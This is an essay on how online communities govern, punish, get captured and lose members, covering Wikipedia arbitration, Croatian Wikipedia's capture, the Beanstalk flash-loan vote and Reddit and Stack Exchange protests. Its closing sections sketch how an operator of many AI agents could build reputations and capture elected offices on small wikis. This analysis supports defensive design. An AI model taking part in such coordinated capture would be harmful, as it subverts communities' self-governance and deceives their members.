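A ban is an order that an editor could ignore, so administrators enforce it with blocks, which are software settings that stop an account or a network address from editing. In a dispute about the Church of Scientology, the committee had all edits from the church's own addresses blocked. The committee could rely on more than 1,500 administrators in 2009, whereas LambdaMOO's arbitrators needed one of a few wizards to carry out most of their punishments.

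The lower stages seem to have taken over much of the committee's work. Hoffman and Mehra report 373 completed cases by the end of 2008, or about 75 a year. Grisel counted 524 by July 2020, so the rate after 2008 was about 13 a year. An arbitrator had already told Hoffman and Mehra that the lower stages allowed Wikipedia to grow with so few arbitrations. Fewer cases don't necessarily mean less conflict, since punishments may now come from administrators and noticeboards instead.

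### Do well-connected editors get lighter punishments?

Hoffman and Mehra studied 268 decisions the committee made from January 2005 to September 2007, comparing what it found the parties had done with what it ordered. They identified more than thirty kinds of misconduct, from incivility to misusing research, and found that the remedies corresponded closely to the misconduct. The committee tended to expel people whose behaviour was especially vile or who hid their biases, and to keep people who had broken rules but wanted to improve articles. Hoffman and Mehra call this "weeding out" and "weeding in", and argue that it suits an encyclopedia, which needs people to go on disagreeing about its articles.

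This shows that the committee was consistent, but not that it was fair, because the committee wrote both the findings and the remedies. It could have been lenient towards a popular editor by recording the misconduct as milder than it was and then ordering a milder remedy, and the two would still have matched.

Grisel looked for this kind of leniency in all 524 cases from 2004 to 2020. The study estimates how well connected editors are by counting their edits to pages about Wikipedia's policies and governance, because people who take part in these discussions tend to be prominent. The median party to a case had made 1,170 such edits, not counting the associated discussion pages. Apart from warnings, which mostly went to people with few of these edits, more severe remedies tended to go to people who were less involved in governance. Grisel also sets aside people who lost their powers as administrators,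 whose median was 2,738, because administrators are prominent by definition.

This pattern may arise because experienced editors know the rules better and commit milder offences, or because they have friends who protect them. Grisel interviewed 28 people, including arbitrators and editors whom the committee had punished, and concluded that protection matters. One arbitrator acknowledged that the committee gives "longtime contributors more leeway". Others described "unblockables", editors with so many friends that it was almost impossible to punish them.

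These friends can help openly, because the committee accepts statements from people who aren't parties to the case. In a dispute about articles on drug prices, at least thirty editors submitted one. Wikipedia forbids "canvassing", which means notifying people to influence the outcome of a discussion, but well-connected editors told Grisel that they coordinated outside the site, where others were unlikely to notice. The accused may face more allegations than they have time or space to answer.

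The committee's purpose may also favour the larger group. According to its guide, arbitration aims to "break the back" of a dispute. If ten editors are quarrelling with one, removing the one is the quickest way to restore peace, whoever was right. An editor who had been on the losing side described this reasoning to Grisel in almost the same terms.

The interviews are good evidence that connections sometimes matter, particularly where arbitrators said so against their own interest. They are weaker evidence of how much connections matter, because editors who lost have a reason to blame their opponents' friends. The statistics can't settle that question either, since Grisel assumes that harsher remedies generally follow worse offences and has no separate measure of what people did. A better test would be to have outsiders read the original edits without knowing who made them, then compare the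 punishments of well-connected and isolated editors who did much the same thing.

### Do bans work?

A punishment can work by deterring people from misbehaving, keeping offenders out, or correcting the behavior of those who stay or return. The same ban can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another.

Deleting Mr. Bungle barely kept the student behind him out of LambdaMOO. The student needed only a new Internet account to register again, and within days he was back as Dr. Jest, whom other players soon recognised. At first the deletion seemed to have corrected him a little, as Dibbell found Dr. Jest still obsessed with dark themes but much less aggressive. Stivale reports, however, that Dr. Jest began a campaign of abuse after Dibbell's article came out, and LambdaMOO's new arbitration system expelled him too.

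We can't tell from the studies of Wikipedia's committee whether its punishments have any of these effects, because Hoffman and Mehra, like Grisel, analysed what the committee ordered, not how editors behaved afterwards. A topic ban seems designed to exclude an editor from one subject and correct their behaviour elsewhere, but someone would have to follow banned editors' later work to find out whether it does.

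Researchers have done this kind of follow-up on Reddit, though for the company's bans of whole forums rather than a community's bans of its members. In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum, for breaking its policy against harassment. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined the effects using more than 100 million posts and comments from across the site. They compiled lists of hateful terms to track what the forums' former users wrote elsewhere on Reddit.

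More of these users stopped using their accounts than would have been expected without the ban. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Many moved to other subreddits, but hate speech in those subreddits didn't change significantly, so the ban had not simply moved the problem elsewhere on the site.

The departures measure exclusion, although some people who abandoned their accounts may have opened new ones. The change in behaviour among users who stayed measures correction, at least on Reddit. A count of hateful terms can't show whether these users had changed their minds, found new words, or lost the company in which they used the old ones. The reason may not matter much to the subreddits that received them.

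The study doesn't measure deterrence, which would require studying people who knew Reddit might punish them but had not been punished. The experiment on r/science comes closer, but its message both explained the rules and mentioned the moderators, so the improvement could have come from better information as much as from fear of punishment.

Data from Reddit alone could not show what people did after leaving the site. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities that had set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both communities shrank when they moved, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But former users of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity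 and radicalisation on the new site. The study found no comparable increase among former users of r/Incels.

This also measures exclusion, but by looking at what the excluded people did next. In the case of r/The_Donald, it suggests that the ban made their behaviour worse rather than correcting it. Reddit can reasonably count both bans as successes, because it wanted the behaviour off its own site. For everybody else, the result depends on whether a large, somewhat toxic community does more harm than a smaller, more toxic one. The answer probably depends on the kind of harm. A smaller community recruits fewer people and has fewer members to join in harassment, but if the danger is that one member will become violent, a more extreme group could be worse even if it is much smaller.

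## How does a small group take control of a community?

Blocks and bans protect a community only if the people who impose them are acting on its behalf. For about ten years, administrators on the Croatian Wikipedia used them against editors who objected to far-right bias in its articles. This is a case of capture, in which a small group controls a community's governing offices and uses them for its own ends. Concentrated power makes capture easier, because there are fewer people to win over or replace. It doesn't always lead to capture, since a few people can also run a community well and in everyone's interest.

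### Why power concentrates

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy". He argued that as an organisation grows and becomes more complicated, a small group of leaders ends up running it, and that these leaders come to care more about preserving the organisation than about what its members want.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested this on 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, the site that later became Fandom. They had a record of every edit from Wikia's founding in 2004 to April 2010, and found three changes that went with growth:

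- **New administrators became rarer.** When a wiki had about 2.7 times as many registered contributors, the odds that it would add an administrator in a given week were 19% lower. For a wiki with ten times as many contributors, this works out at about 38% lower.
- **Administrators did more of the governing.** With total activity on a wiki's administrative pages held constant, 1% more accounts went with 3% more administrative edits by administrators.
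- **Administrators undid more of other veterans' work.** With the amount of editing by experienced members held constant, 1% more accounts went with 5% more reversals of their edits by administrators.

The last two figures can't hold over a wide range, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. If the figures did hold, a wiki that doubled its accounts would have about eight times as many administrative edits by administrators, out of the same total, and about thirty times as many reversals.

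Shaw and Hill treat the reversals as a sign that administrators had begun to impose their own interests on other members. That is possible, but larger wikis may have stricter standards, which would lead to more reversals even if administrators were acting in everyone's interest. Some wikis stayed more democratic than others, so Michels' "law" is at most a tendency.

In *Governable Spaces* (2024), Schneider puts more of the blame on software. The book develops the idea of implicit feudalism, which Schneider had also used in work with Frey. For example, a person who starts a Facebook group stays in charge of it, and the members have no button for holding an election or removing the founder. It is unsurprising that researchers keep finding oligarchies if the available tools provide only for rulers and subjects.

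Schneider traces this arrangement to the bulletin boards of the late 1970s and 1980s, which people reached by telephone and which usually ran on a computer in somebody's home. The owner could remove any message or user, or shut the board down. This made some sense, because users were guests in the owner's house and the law might hold the owner responsible for what they posted. Later platforms kept the arrangement even though their administrators no longer owned the machine. Schneider gives one reason in *Implicit Feudalism* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021), a short version of the argument. America Online got into trouble under labour law for paying volunteer moderators with small discounts, after which power over other users became the expected reward for the work.

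Some online communities have escaped control by a founder or small group. The members of OneNet, a network of bulletin boards with its own constitution, voted out its founder. The programming language Python moved to an elected board after its "benevolent dictator" resigned in 2018. But online communities usually have to invent such procedures or build special software for them. The neighbourhood garden club that Schneider's mother presided over, by contrast, had eight pages of bylaws much like those of countless other clubs.

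We can't tell from Shaw and Hill's data whether Michels or Schneider is closer to the truth, because all 683 wikis ran on the same company's platform. Software defaults explain why administrators are powerful from the start, and they help explain why members can't stop administrators from becoming more dominant as a wiki grows. They don't so easily explain why that dominance increases. Comparing communities that used the same software but turned out differently would be more useful.

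### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but by early 2003 each language had its own Wikipedia, alongside an older joint edition in Serbo-Croatian. The founders of the Croatian edition became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed editors about what happened next.

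The new group's control rested largely on two offices, bureaucrat and checkuser. Bureaucrats can appoint and remove administrators. Checkusers can see the network addresses behind accounts, which helps reveal when one person is posing as several.

For a time, one leader of the group was practically the only active bureaucrat, so people who wanted to become administrators needed personal connections to the group. A second leader set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them on Wikipedia as the general view. This leader also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated account data to try to escape blame.

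The group relied on sock puppets, extra accounts that pose as other people. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* (2021), one administrator used them to manipulate discussions and elections to office. This made it especially valuable for the group to have its own members as checkusers, the people whose job was to detect such accounts.

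Private coordination alone doesn't amount to capture. On Croatian Wikipedia, the private group also decided who held office. Grisel found that well-connected editors on English Wikipedia coordinate outside the site too, and gathering evidence in private before making an accusation is sometimes sensible. One interviewee, a steward (a volunteer with powers across all the Wikipedias), thought such groups pose little risk on English Wikipedia, where existing institutions are hard to take over.

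The group that controlled Croatian Wikipedia used its power to change what readers learned about the Second World War. The Ustaše, a fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state, massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. Editors of the English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias described its camp at Jasenovac as a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". The article also gave equal weight to historians' estimates of the number of victims and the much lower estimates of Holocaust deniers.

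Editors who objected had little protection. One administrator blocked somebody for pointing out the far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted material on LGBT subjects over minor problems with language or style. Croatian Wikipedia had no adopted policy on when administrators could block people, and its page about administrators included no procedure for removing one. Many editors stopped contributing, which left fewer people to resist.

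### How outsiders ended it

The group stayed in control for years after people began to complain. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) dates editors' first complaints to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. In 2013, editors raised the problem on Meta-Wiki, the site where members of all the Wikipedias discuss shared issues, and a Facebook page began to expose the worst articles. Several Croatian editors tried to regain control and failed.

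Kubura, the administrator whom Smallbones names as the group's leader, was finally banned from every Wikimedia project in November 2020 after a discussion on Meta-Wiki. Volunteers also removed many of the other administrators. The Record reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, got involved after the sock puppets were discovered. It probably helped that outsiders can check who controls an account more easily than they can judge a historical dispute in a language they don't read.

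The Foundation then hired an outside expert to write a report, which it published in 2021 without naming the author. The expert called the case "project capture" and warned that the banned administrators might return under new accounts. The expert recommended that Croatian Wikipedia choose its administrators together with the neighbouring editions and consider merging with them, and also called the failure of the complaint process on Meta-Wiki a serious weakness in how Wikipedia governs itself. A Foundation official, Jan Eissfeldt, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation hadn't adequately understood the risks of splitting one language community into several Wikipedias.

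Ostrom's principle that outside authorities should respect a community's right to organise can protect a small group that has taken control. Wikipedia's language editions have a great deal of autonomy, and for years this protected the people who had taken over one of them. The other members needed outside help because they could no longer use their own institutions.

### Why Croatian and not Serbian Wikipedia?

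Serbian Wikipedia is the same age as the Croatian edition and uses the same software. Since 2016 it has averaged 318 active editors a month, compared with 181 for the Croatian edition, and each has reached about four million devices. Nationalists had reason to want control of both. In 2022, Kharazian and colleagues conducted 15 interviews to find out why only the Croatian edition seemed to have been captured. They interviewed five Croatian editors, four Serbian editors, and six people who worked mainly across several Wikipedias or on the English one. The researchers propose that capture became possible because three conditions occurred together.

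One reason a small group was able to capture Croatian Wikipedia was that it was worth taking, with a large audience and a community in which national stories mattered. The Bosnian edition had far fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian one attracted people who were tired of nationalist disputes. This may explain why nobody captured those two, but it can't explain why the Serbian edition wasn't captured.

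How each community filled its offices seems to have mattered. One of the founders of Serbian Wikipedia said that, in its early days, anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. This gave power to people who disagreed with one another. One editor estimated that liberals and right-wingers were split about evenly. A group that wanted control would have had to work around many officeholders, including its political opponents.

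The remaining condition was that Croatian Wikipedia ran on personal relationships instead of formal rules. The Serbian edition had written procedures for removing administrators and limits on when they could block people. Only accounts that had been active for at least three months and had made enough recent edits could vote in administrator elections, which made sock puppets less useful. Serbia also had a well-organised local Wikimedia association, whose public work brought more outside attention to the encyclopedia.

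Rules can restrain people in authority without treating everyone the same. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (Chakraborti, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) analysed 328 policy statements from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports more than 350 open-source projects. More of the rules applied to ordinary participants than to people in authority, but words such as "must" were about equally common in both sets. However, that comparison rests on only 63 statements, and a written rule may not restrain anybody if the people in authority also enforce it.

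The explanation for Croatia is plausible, but we can't tell from two communities which of the three conditions mattered most. The communities also differed in other ways. For example, Serbian Wikipedia had more potential editors, because Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian about 4.9 million.

The interviews also have gaps. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, so they conducted the interviews in English and checked machine translations of governance discussions. They contacted two former Croatian administrators who were reportedly central to the takeover, but neither replied. The interviewees mostly saw capture as a threat and already knew the outcome, which may have made early differences look more important than they seemed at the time.

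It's also hard to tell causes from effects. A group that controls a community has no reason to write rules against itself, so the missing rules may have been partly a result of the takeover. Missing rules clearly weren't enough to cause a takeover on their own. In October 2022, nearly two years after Kubura's ban, Croatian Wikipedia was still discussing a proposed policy on blocks, yet interviewees described a much healthier community under its new administrators. This fits the idea that a takeover requires several conditions at once.

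Complaints about other Wikipedias suggest that the Croatian case isn't unique. Editors accused leaders of the Azerbaijani Wikipedia of misusing blocks, operating sock puppets and making decisions in WhatsApp and Facebook groups, while articles distorted the history of the Armenian genocide. In September 2021, the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users over what it called infiltration. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reports that the Foundation had banned only 93 users since 2012, including these seven, so a captured community could hardly count on the Foundation to intervene.

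More recent events have made Serbian Wikipedia a less reassuring comparison. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that on 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors from all Wikimedia projects, including administrators and other highly active members. Serbian magazines had accused the encyclopedia of nationalist and pro-government bias, but the Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans. An experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six didn't appear to be a coordinated group and included both supporters and opponents of the government.

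If the Foundation acted because a faction had taken control, early openness and formal rules didn't give Serbian Wikipedia lasting protection. If it acted because of harassment or other individual misconduct, the comparison may still stand. Without the reasons, neither outsiders nor most Serbian editors, some of whom signed an open letter of protest, can tell which it was. An outside authority can rescue a community from capture, but members also need a way to check that it is doing so.

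### Buying a majority: Beanstalk

The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia took several people years, but in April 2022 an attacker gained control of Beanstalk in about a day. Beanstalk was a financial system on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a digital currency, Bean, meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money received voting power through a token called Stalk, and software carried out whatever the voters approved.

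An emergency proposal could take effect after 24 hours if it had two thirds of the vote. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* and Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describe how the attacker used this rule:

1. The attacker deposited some Beans, which gave them the right to make a proposal, and submitted one that would transfer Beanstalk's assets to them.
2. They waited 24 hours.
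3. They took out a "flash loan" of more than a billion dollars. This kind of loan needs no security, because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction or the whole transaction is cancelled.
4. They deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk, which immediately gave them more than two thirds of the voting power.
5. They approved the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loan, all in that one transaction.

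The attacker borrowed money that Beanstalk converted into votes. The rules allowed this because they counted voting power at the moment of the decision, regardless of how long anyone had held it. Honest members had a day to examine the proposal, but they couldn't respond to the attacker's majority during that time because it didn't exist yet.

Reports of the damage differ because they count different things. The Chain Bulletin's *Beanstalk Farms Loses $182M Following Exploit* gives the value of everything in the system, while Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) counts only the assets other than Beanstalk's own, about 77 million dollars. The remaining 105 million or so was presumably in Beans and related tokens, valued at a dollar per Bean even though the attack broke the Bean's link to the dollar. CertiK's estimate of the attacker's profit, 76 million dollars, is close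 to the amount taken in outside assets.

Beanstalk could have counted only votes that people already held at an earlier date. Serbian Wikipedia's three-month rule works similarly, and so did LambdaMOO's requirement that a character be 30 days old before its player could start a petition. Such rules don't identify dishonest voters, but they prevent anyone from acquiring a majority and using it in the same minute.

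After the attack, Beanstalk's development team temporarily switched off the voting system and paused everything. The team evidently still had a power that the voters didn't control, much like LambdaMOO's wizards. Using it may have been sensible, but its existence meant that a small group could have taken control of Beanstalk through either the vote or the team.

### What would AI agents make cheaper?

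None of these takeovers depended on AI agents, so we can only infer how agents would change them. The Croatian group needed time, trusted people and control of a few scarce positions of authority. An operator of many agents could supply some of these more easily than the rest.

AI accounts would let an attacker build a reputation with much less personal effort. A human attacker has to do the work personally, as somebody did for more than two years before planting a backdoor in the open-source program xz. An operator with a hundred AI accounts would still have to wait out a three-month waiting period, but all the accounts can make useful edits and build reputations during it. Waiting periods would still stop a sudden attack like the one on Beanstalk, but would be a weaker defence against a patient operator.

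AI agents might make it even easier to assemble a trusted group. Any member of the Croatian group could have changed sides or leaked its private messages. An operator could run more copies of an agent instead of recruiting accomplices, and the copies wouldn't need a chat channel to agree on a position. But copies of the same model may write and vote in recognisably similar ways, and anyone who traces them to one operator can remove them all together. Some models might also refuse to take part.

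An operator can't create more bureaucrats or checkusers just by creating more accounts. But communities that are short of volunteers may be glad to appoint any account that works hard. Bluerasberry and colleagues counted ten active administrators on Serbian Wikipedia in April 2026, and 411 on English Wikipedia, a record low. On Serbian Wikipedia, an operator could use some accounts to vote for others, and eleven successful candidates would outnumber the existing active administrators.

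Serbian Wikipedia's early practice of giving power to almost anyone who stayed for a month worked because the newcomers were different people with different opinions. The same practice would be dangerous in a community with AI members, because one operator could fill the offices with a hundred agents without adding a second opinion. An open community with AI members would therefore need to count operators rather than accounts when it elects or appoints officeholders. It would need the same protection in its procedures for removing them, since an operator with enough votes to win an office could also use those votes to keep it.

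## What happens when members leave?

On Croatian Wikipedia, members leaving helped the group in charge, because those who left were its opponents. But the possibility of leaving can also restrain rulers who depend on members' work, because it gives them a reason to listen to people who could do that work elsewhere. Online, members can sometimes take a copy of everything they have made with them.

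### What members can and can't take

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, as long as they credit the contributors and keep the same licence. Open-source licences give similar permission for code. If Wikipedia's rulers became intolerable, editors could fork it by copying all the articles to another server and continuing to edit them there. The old site would keep its name, its web address, the user accounts, and the readers who arrive out of habit or through search engines.

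An established site is hard to replace, because each person's choice depends on everybody else's. Suppose 900 people use a site, and each values a site in proportion to the number of people on it. A rival has better rulers, so they would value it twice as highly at the same size. Everybody would gain if they all moved, but the first to arrive would find it empty. Moving is better for an individual only once more than 300 have gone. After that, departures can cascade, because each one makes the old site less attractive to those who remain. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter et al., 2025) cites earlier research that found such cascades.

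Anyone has the right to copy, not only members with a grievance. In 2023, new projects forked the Russian and Chinese Wikipedias to produce encyclopedias that would comply with Russian and Chinese government policies.

### Two exits that worked

In February 2002, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger mentioned on a mailing list that Bomis, the company that paid for the site, might soon sell advertisements on it. Edgar Enyedy, a volunteer on the nine-month-old Spanish edition, objected. Sanger and Jimmy Wales replied that they had no immediate plans for advertising, but Enyedy persuaded most of the Spanish editors to leave anyway. They copied the articles to a server at the University of Seville and opened Enciclopedia Libre on 26 February. By the end of the year it had more than 10,000 articles, while the Spanish Wikipedia was almost inactive.

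Wikipedia never sold advertising. It moved from a .com to a .org address later in 2002, and the next year Wales set up the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation to run it. The fork probably contributed to these decisions, since it showed that volunteers would leave. It is hard to say how much, because the advertisements were partly meant to pay Sanger's salary, and he resigned within days of the fork.

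The fork itself didn't last. People who had heard of Wikipedia but not of the quarrel rebuilt the Spanish edition, which overtook Enciclopedia Libre in 2004 and now has more than two million articles. Enciclopedia Libre had one active user in September 2023. The editors had left at a good time, when the Spanish Wikipedia had few readers to lose, but their new site didn't benefit from Wikipedia's growing fame.

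The exit from Freenode was more permanent. Freenode was a volunteer-run chat network where many open-source projects had their discussion channels. In 2017, its head of staff transferred the company behind it to the entrepreneur Andrew Lee. In May 2021, the volunteer staff and Lee fell out over who controlled the network. At least 14 staff members resigned over what some called a hostile takeover, and former staff opened a replacement, Libera Chat, on 19 May.

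The people who left Freenode could copy very little. Lee kept the name, the address and the account records, so everybody had to register their nicknames and channels again. The loss mattered less than it would for an encyclopedia, since few people need last year's chat messages. The people who knew how to run the network had moved, and whole projects followed them. Arch Linux, CentOS, FreeBSD and the Free Software Foundation were among the organisations that left Freenode for Libera Chat or another network. A project could announce the new address on its own website, and its members could stay connected to both networks while others moved.

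Freenode's new management also drove people away. It seized hundreds of channels, many of which mentioned Libera Chat in their descriptions, and in June it switched software without carrying over account records. Even people who wanted to stay then had to register again, which removed one of the main reasons for staying. Libera Chat, a non-profit run by volunteers, averaged about 31,000 users in July 2025.

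The Spanish editors seem to have changed what Wikipedia's rulers did, although their own project declined. The Freenode volunteers replaced the institution without changing its ruler's mind.

### The Reddit blackout

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, the interface through which other programs read and post on the site. The company mainly wanted AI developers to pay for the data they used to train models. But the developer of Apollo, a phone app for Reddit with about 900,000 daily users, expected to owe 20 million dollars a year at the price of 24 cents per 1,000 requests. Some moderators relied on such apps, including the moderators of r/Blind, who needed features for blind users that Reddit's own app lacked. Protesters wanted terms that would let the apps keep operating, and guarantees for moderation tools and accessibility.

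Almost 7,000 subreddits went private on 12 June 2023, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment running on Reddit at the time. They included r/funny, r/gaming and r/science. Reddit kept its new API charges, exempting only moderation tools and non-commercial accessibility apps. It warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their forums closed, and it removed some. Apollo and several other apps shut down at the end of June.

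A smaller blackout in July 2015 worked better than the one in 2023. Moderators closed 2,278 subreddits to demand better tools and better coordination with the company, and Social Media Collective (2016) reports that they succeeded. This was probably because the company could promise better tools without giving up much, whereas in 2023 it was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted the income from its data.

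Waltenberger and colleagues tracked 9,125 people who had posted in forums devoted to six of the apps. On average, 22% fewer of them were active each day in the four months after July than in the four months before June. About 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so. On 30 June, 331 people made their last comment, compared with about six on an ordinary day.

Some of the 22% is probably normal turnover. At six departures a day, about 1,100 people in the sample would have stopped commenting within six months anyway. Even if none of it was normal turnover, the losses were too small to matter to Reddit. The study found no clear effect on total activity in the ten large forums these users liked most. The users could reach the same forums and people through Reddit's own app, and most of them did.

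Reddit has since gone further. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company decided to end its RSS feeds, which let people follow a forum without visiting the site. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the public API will close as well, and that moderators' tools will have to move to Reddit's own developer platform. The company again blamed automated data collection. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the software developer Jeff Johnson, who planned to quit but regretted having to close the support forum he ran for his product. Losing the API will also make it harder for members who leave to copy their forum's discussions to another site.

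### The Stack Exchange strike

Stack Exchange is a network of 173 question-and-answer sites whose users elect their moderators. The largest is Stack Overflow, for programmers. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, newcomers began posting its answers to earn reputation points, and moderators banned the practice. At the end of May 2023, the company told moderators to stop suspending people for it. The company's private instructions to them differed from the policy it published.

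The strike began on 5 June. The strikers wanted the company to withdraw the policy, reveal its private instructions, and consult them before making major changes. By 9 June, more than 1,100 people had signed the strike letter, including over 100 of the network's 538 elected moderators, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023) reports that 15 of the 24 moderators on Stack Overflow itself took part. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, a bot that finds spam, and spam stayed up longer.

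*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI policy only triggered the strike. The study draws on 2,070 messages and 14 interviews. Many interviewees traced the conflict to 2019, when the company dismissed a popular moderator known as Monica without a clear explanation. One former moderator thought the same AI dispute would not have caused a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company. The interviewees knew how the dispute had ended, which may have affected their accounts, but the messages from 2023 contain the same complaints.

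Each side chose three negotiators, and they reached an agreement on 2 August:

- Moderators could remove an answer on the basis of one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones, although company staff had to approve each sign.
- Moderators would have at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network.
- The company would keep publishing its data for free, though DevClass, a software news site, notes that it reserved the right to charge AI companies.
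- Moderators would be able to vote on whether the company had broken its agreement with them. If it had, it would have to reverse its actions and apologise.

The last point comes close to effective voice, but the provisional rules set a high threshold, requiring at least a fifth of all moderators to vote and nine tenths of those voting to agree. Still, the strikers had clearly won something, and in a poll the wider community favoured ending the strike by 130 votes to 7.

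These volunteers probably did better than Reddit's because their main demand cost the company little and the company couldn't quickly replace them. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that Stack Overflow's volunteers had the most leverage, since the site's queues of unreviewed posts would fill up immediately. Striking also avoids the main difficulty of leaving, which is finding somewhere else to go.

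After the dispute in 2019, some Stack Exchange members who wanted to leave started Codidact, a similar site run by a non-profit, and more people moved there for good in 2023. The licence allowed Codidact to import Stack Exchange's answers, but the site had too few volunteers to do this on a large scale. Codidact remained small, and one user who liked it stayed on Stack Exchange because that was where people answered questions. Another interviewee said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

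When MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, joined the network in 2013, its non-profit owner secured the right to leave with both its data and its web address. If it left, readers who typed the usual address would reach the new site without having to decide whether to follow. Few communities have such an agreement, and the best time to ask for one is before joining a platform, while the platform still wants them.

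### Federated networks

Mastodon is designed to make leaving easier. Somebody who dislikes an administrator can open an account on another server and still talk to the same people. The software can transfer a member's followers to the new account, but it leaves old posts behind, and the person's address changes because it includes the server's name. The transfer also depends on the old server, so a member whose server has suddenly shut down, or whose administrator has deleted the account, must start again.

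Administrators can also disconnect their servers from one another. An administrator who blocks another server protects their own users but punishes everyone on the other server, including people who did nothing wrong. The practice is older than the web. In 1990, a server at Berkeley let anyone connect a new server to Internet Relay Chat, the system Freenode later used, and some people did so to sabotage others. Operators of other servers disconnected from it and formed their own network, EFnet, which still exists.

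Disconnecting a group doesn't stop its activity. After Reddit acted against far-left forums, many of their members moved to Lemmygrad, a server on the federated network Lemmy. *Exploring Left-Wing Extremism on the Decentralized Web* (2025) found that Lemmygrad's active users rose from 53 in February 2022 to 669 two months later, while monthly posts more than tripled to almost 15,000. The share of highly toxic posts also reached new highs. r/The_Donald followed a similar pattern, except that it lost members when it moved.

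Moving within a federated network is much easier than moving to one. Waltenberger and colleagues cite research on people who went from Twitter to Mastodon after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Many kept using both and eventually returned to Twitter. Reddit users who left for Voat after the bans of 2015 had a related problem. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* recounts that alternatives to Reddit struggled to offer the same variety of communities.

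### Why did people stop asking questions on Stack Overflow?

People can also leave without protesting or choosing a rival community. DevClass counted new questions on Stack Overflow and found that they fell by 22.5% in April 2023, 25.6% in May, 24.5% in June and 22.2% in July, compared with the same months of 2022. Visits are a less reliable measure. Some reports said traffic had fallen by 35% to 50%, but the company attributed those figures to a change in its measuring software and estimated an average fall of about 5% for the year.

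The obvious explanation is that programmers were asking AI models instead. Stack Overflow attributed a 14% drop in traffic in April to people trying GPT-4. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study estimating that generative AI had reduced activity on the site, particularly among new users. We would expect to lose these users first, since a model can often answer a beginner's question.

The strike is a poor explanation for the missing questions. The fall was just as large in April, before the dispute began, and it didn't get worse in June and July. Longer-standing distrust of the company could have mattered more, but it would mainly affect regulars, because people who ask a single question have probably never heard of Monica.

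Another study that Wu and colleagues cite found large decreases in both the number and the quality of answers, particularly among heavy users, who may have lost motivation or their sense of belonging. The decreases could be a response to AI-generated posts or to the company's behaviour, or there could simply have been fewer questions to answer.

These figures describe the early months of the decline, and comparing one year with the next can't separate the effect of AI from trends that were already under way. What a community should do depends on why people leave. Better moderation might bring experts back if they left because they were tired of checking machine-written answers, but it won't bring back people who left because a model answers faster.

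### Exit when some members are AI agents

An AI agent has little to lose by leaving a community. It has no habits or old friends there, and its operator can set it running somewhere else within minutes. For the same reason, its departure puts little pressure on the rulers, who can replace it with another copy, unless the community depends on that particular software. Switching off SmokeDetector hurt Stack Exchange, but its human operators made that decision. If a community relied on agents for its daily work, their operators could hurt it in the same way, and so could the model developer, who could withdraw the model from all of those operators at once.

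AI contributions can give human volunteers reasons to leave. The Stack Exchange strikers complained that a model could write a plausible answer in seconds, while checking it took as long as before. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Reddit's moderators reported similar extra work and damage to the social value of their communities. If some moderators quit, the rest have more to check, which may lead more of them to quit. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organization loses the members whose complaints might have improved it.

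Rulers may not notice when people leave. Falling activity is normally their sign that something is wrong, but total activity can hold steady if AI agents keep posting. A community with AI members would therefore need to count human contributions separately, which it can only do if it knows which accounts are human.

AI could also give rulers less reason to treat a fork as a sign that members are unhappy. Enyedy had to persuade other editors to leave, so their departure was evidence of discontent. Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, took many articles from Wikipedia without needing to recruit its editors. A single dissatisfied member could now do something similar and have agents maintain the copy. This makes it easier to produce a rival, though not to find readers for it.

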